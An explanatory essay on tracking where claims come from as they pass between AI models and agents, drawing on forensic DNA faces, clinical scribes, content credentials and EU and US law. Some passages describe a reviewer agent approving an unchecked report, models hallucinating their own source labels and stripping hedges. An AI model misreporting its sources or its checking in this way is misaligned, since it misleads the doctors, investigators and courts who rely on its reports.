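| Statement | The person who left this DNA looks like this drawing | The patient should continue tacrolimus |
| Claim label | Colouring and face shape: inferred. Age 25 and average weight: generated, by default | Inferred from speech |
| Source pointer | Laboratory results for sample 12 | Recording of the visit, from 14:32 |
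| Model and version | Phenotyping program 3.1, finished by an artist | Scribe 5.0 |
| Alternatives and probabilities | Brown eyes 90%, other colours 10%. Face shape: no tested probabilities | Stop tacrolimus. No probabilities available |
| Who checked it, and against what | Nobody. There is no photograph to compare it with | A doctor signed the note. Nobody compared this line with the recording |
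| Unsuitable uses | Face recognition searches, identifying a person | Refills and automatic drug warnings, until someone checks it |

Software can act on the "unsuitable uses" field more easily than on any other. Parabon's terms already warned against using its faces in face recognition searches, but a detective asked for such a search anyway. If the search program checked this field, it could reject the image whether or not the detective had read the terms.

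Somebody also has to decide what counts as unsuitable. In 2025, Wagner and colleagues searched for guidance from forensic and genetics societies on predicting faces from DNA and found none. They propose that a system can claim accuracy for individuals only if its predicted face differs less from the person's real face than the most similar other person's face does. Difface's published error was more than twice that limit, though the comparison used a different group of people.

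The drug record is useful mainly because it can change. Once the doctor listens to the recording, the statement becomes "Stop tacrolimus", the label becomes "quoted", and the record names the doctor who checked it. The old statement should stay in the system, marked as refuted. Sorin and Klang note that things such as referrals, orders, billing codes and quality measures may rely on a signed note. If each one includes a pointer to the original statement, software can find them and pass on the correction. Sorin and Klang also warn that when the reason for a plan is missing, a later clinician may follow the plan without knowing why. A pointer to the recording would lead that clinician to the side effects that made the doctor stop the drug.

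### Three rules for passing claims on

*A derived claim keeps the labels of its inputs.* The 8.3% increase in Boeing's costs was a calculation, and the label "calculated" alone would make it sound trustworthy. Under this rule, its label would be "calculated from a figure that a model reported and nobody checked". Without the rule, any system could make a guess look like a fact by doing arithmetic on it.

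Labels pile up. After ten steps, nearly every claim will have a model's guess among its sources, and a warning on everything is useless. A system can drop an input's label if the conclusion would be the same whether or not that input was true, because an error in the input then can't affect the conclusion. The rule for inheriting labels doesn't apply to probabilities. A conclusion that follows from either of two independent guesses is more likely to be true than either guess alone, so it shouldn't simply inherit the lower probability.

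*Only a new observation or a check against the source can raise a claim's standing.* Rewording a claim or signing off on it without reading it adds no evidence. The Reviewer in the Boeing chain approved the report because it was consistent, but it would have been just as consistent if every figure had been wrong in the same way. A recalculation can raise confidence in the arithmetic, since the inputs are the source for that step, but not in the inputs.

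This rule is hardest to defend when the second model has relevant knowledge of its own. In the general-knowledge chain, later agents corrected claims about photosynthesis without looking anything up. A strict system would ignore their agreement and lose some real information. It seems better to store such agreement as a separate opinion, labelled as coming from a model's training, and let the receiver decide how much weight to give it. The rule should also apply only to agreement. An unsupported doubt from another model is reason enough to lower a claim's standing until someone checks the source, because an unnecessary check usually does less harm than an undetected error.

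*Claims that share a source count once.* Software can check for this by following the source pointers back from each claim until it reaches an observation or a statement with no earlier source. If two paths meet, the claims aren't independent. A doctor who finds tacrolimus in the note, the summary and the refill history would then see one source instead of three.

Counting once is a cautious default that can discard real evidence, as the tests by Shao and colleagues showed. A designer should use it unless they have measured how strongly the errors are correlated, in which case they can calculate a more exact count. The rule also doesn't account for ancestors that nobody recorded, such as a web page that two models were both trained on.

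### Do labels survive, and does anyone use them?

In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, in a description they had to open. The same month, the publication Indicator reported a larger test in which five platforms correctly labeled about 30% of just over 500 AI-generated posts. Several of the companies involved, including Meta and TikTok, had joined C2PA, the group that develops the Content Credentials standard.

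Platforms usually compress or convert uploaded files, which can remove the manifest, and a screenshot doesn't include it. C2PA addresses this by keeping a copy of the manifest online and embedding a watermark in the picture that links to the copy. This works only if the platform checks for the watermark and shows viewers the result. Both tests predate the European rules described below, so platforms may do better now.

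Labels may not change what people believe. In the eyewitness experiment by Sim and colleagues, participants accepted a false detail about as often when they knew an AI had written the summary as when they didn't. "AI wrote this" may be too general to help, since it doesn't identify which detail to doubt. The experiment didn't test a label that does, such as "nobody compared this line with the recording".

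Whether a label survives a chain of agents depends mostly on how the system is designed. A model may reword or cut a label written into the prose, as models do with hedges, but an ordinary program can copy it exactly if it is stored as separate data. The label also has to affect what happens next. For example, a program could block any use that the label lists as unsuitable.

### What developers ask of their models

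Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, Claude should be calibrated and acknowledge uncertainty. It should treat documents, search results, tool outputs and results from agents working under it as information rather than instructions, and be sceptical of unreliable websites. In a rule that comes close to a claim label, Claude should treat an approval relayed by an agent that lacks the authority to give it as a report that approval was given, not as the approval itself.

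OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, likewise gives quoted text and tool outputs no authority by default. Authority there means the power to instruct the model. A false cost figure contains no instruction, so a model can follow this rule and still treat the figure as true.

The Model Spec also ranks possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order is sensible for a person who wants a clear reply, but the order of the first two is questionable when the answer goes to another model. A model that guesses correctly and leaves out the hedge passes on a true statement but overstates how well supported it is. Neither document sets out a standard format for labelling where each claim came from, so for now that is up to whoever builds the chain.

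### What the law requires

#### The European Union's Article 50

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output in a form that software can read and to make the marks detectable. Systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026, according to a European Commission press release. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported that day that the marking duties for text, images, audio and video had taken effect. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code that sets out practical steps for complying.

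The law is meant to help people recognise AI-generated content. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which aren't binding, therefore exclude messages that pass only between machines, including agent-to-agent communication, as long as no person sees them. They also exclude a model's intermediate reasoning, and internal systems that extract and structure data without summarising it. In the Boeing chain, only the final report would need a mark, not the three handoffs where the false figure lost its connection to the filing.

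A mark under Article 50 also carries little information. Content that mixes human and AI work counts as synthetic, but the provider doesn't have to keep a full history of where it came from or how it changed. Article 50 doesn't require platforms that only pass content on to preserve the marks, though the Commission strongly encourages them to.

The marking duty doesn't apply to systems that the law authorises for detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes, which could include a program that draws suspects' faces. A separate duty to tell readers that AI wrote a text applies only if the text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Even then, the duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text or had editorial control over it, and someone takes editorial responsibility. An unpublished clinical note falls outside this duty anyway, but the exception shows how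 much the law relies on review, and in the children's emergency department trial, review missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations.

#### California's law on police reports

California's SB 524, in force since January 1, 2026, comes closer to a claim record. It requires police agencies to adopt a policy for official reports written with AI. Each report must carry a notice that AI wrote all or part of it, and the officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed it and that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which video and audio it worked from.

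The footage is a source pointer, and the signature identifies who checked the report. The stored draft may be the most useful part, because a defence lawyer can compare it with the final report and see what the officer changed. EFF reported in 2025 that the police technology company Axon had designed its report-writing program, Draft One, not to save original drafts, which made this comparison impossible.

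SB 524 doesn't require a label on each sentence, so a reader of the final report can't tell whether "the suspect reached for his waistband" came from the audio, the officer's memory or the model. The officer's signature doesn't show the source either if the officer read the draft before trying to recall the event.

#### The proposed US rule on AI evidence

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert witnesses to show that their methods are reliable. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) found that this rule doesn't clearly apply when a party presents AI output without an expert. Its example is a face recognition result introduced by a witness who "pressed the button" but doesn't know how the system works. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards to the output itself.

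Rule 707 is not in force. After mixed public comments, the committee decided in May 2026 not to advance it and revised the draft for further study. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence, and would require notice to the other side. An accompanying note suggests that judges consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce the output. Complete claim records would make those questions much easier for a party to answer.

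Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association considers the rule redundant because existing rules on experts cover sophisticated computer analysis. The committee planned to hear from technology experts in the autumn, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

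Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) presents a different solution from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. At the moment, no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. If a person had told the officer the same thing, it would generally be hearsay. The committee thinks the hearsay rule is a poor fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin answers that the hearsay framework already has well-developed ways of deciding which second-hand statements to admit.

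When one hearsay statement contains another, existing rules require a separate justification for each layer. Under Bellin's approach, a chain of models would presumably need a justification for every handoff, not only for the last output. The abstract doesn't mention this advantage. Like the *Puloka* ruling, both proposals concern only what a court may hear, not what police use to find a suspect.

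### Objections

The most practical objection is that checking takes time. If a doctor spent ten seconds checking the record behind each sentence of a 29-sentence note, this would add nearly five minutes, far more than scribes save. Software would therefore have to fill in most fields automatically, and doctors would have to check only the entries where an error could do serious harm. Checking two drug entries would take twenty seconds, which is less than scribes save. Some people also worry that watermarks make AI writing worse, but Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts reject this.

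Even accurate warnings may have no effect if there are too many of them. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the drug safety alerts in their computer systems. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often correct, but the habit makes it easy to miss an important one. This is a good argument for using labels to block a few specific actions, such as an automatic refill, and otherwise hiding the labels until someone asks to see them.

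False labels are a more serious problem. If a model fills in its own records, it can hallucinate those too. The Researcher would probably have labelled the $71.2 billion as "quoted", because the figure looked like a quotation. Software should therefore assign that label only after finding the figure in the right line of the filing. In this case it would have found $63.1 billion and caught the error before the first handoff. No such simple test exists for "inferred". Labels from hardware can also be false. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its image authentication service after a photographer showed that one of its cameras could be made to sign a picture it hadn't taken.

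Labels can also change how people read the unlabeled claims around them. Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. A blank label should therefore mean "unknown", and software should display it that way. Treating every unchecked claim as false is also a mistake. Bahamonde points out that unverified is not the same as false, and a doctor who ignored every unchecked allergy could harm a patient.

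Source labels can't mark a claim that was left out. Sorin and Klang give the example of a note that omits a patient's shortness of breath, so the next clinician doesn't know anyone discussed it. Finding an omission requires checking the recording for anything missing from the note, rather than tracing each statement in the note back to its source.

Keeping recordings for that purpose creates a privacy problem. A consultation may include remarks about relatives or details the patient never wanted in the record, and a photograph's credentials can reveal who took it and where. Storing a hash instead of the recording protects the contents, but a hash can only confirm that a recording is unchanged, not show what the doctor decided about tacrolimus. A hospital could restrict access to the recording and delete it once a doctor has checked the important entries. The record should then show that the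 source for every other entry no longer exists, so that nobody later assumes they can still check those entries.
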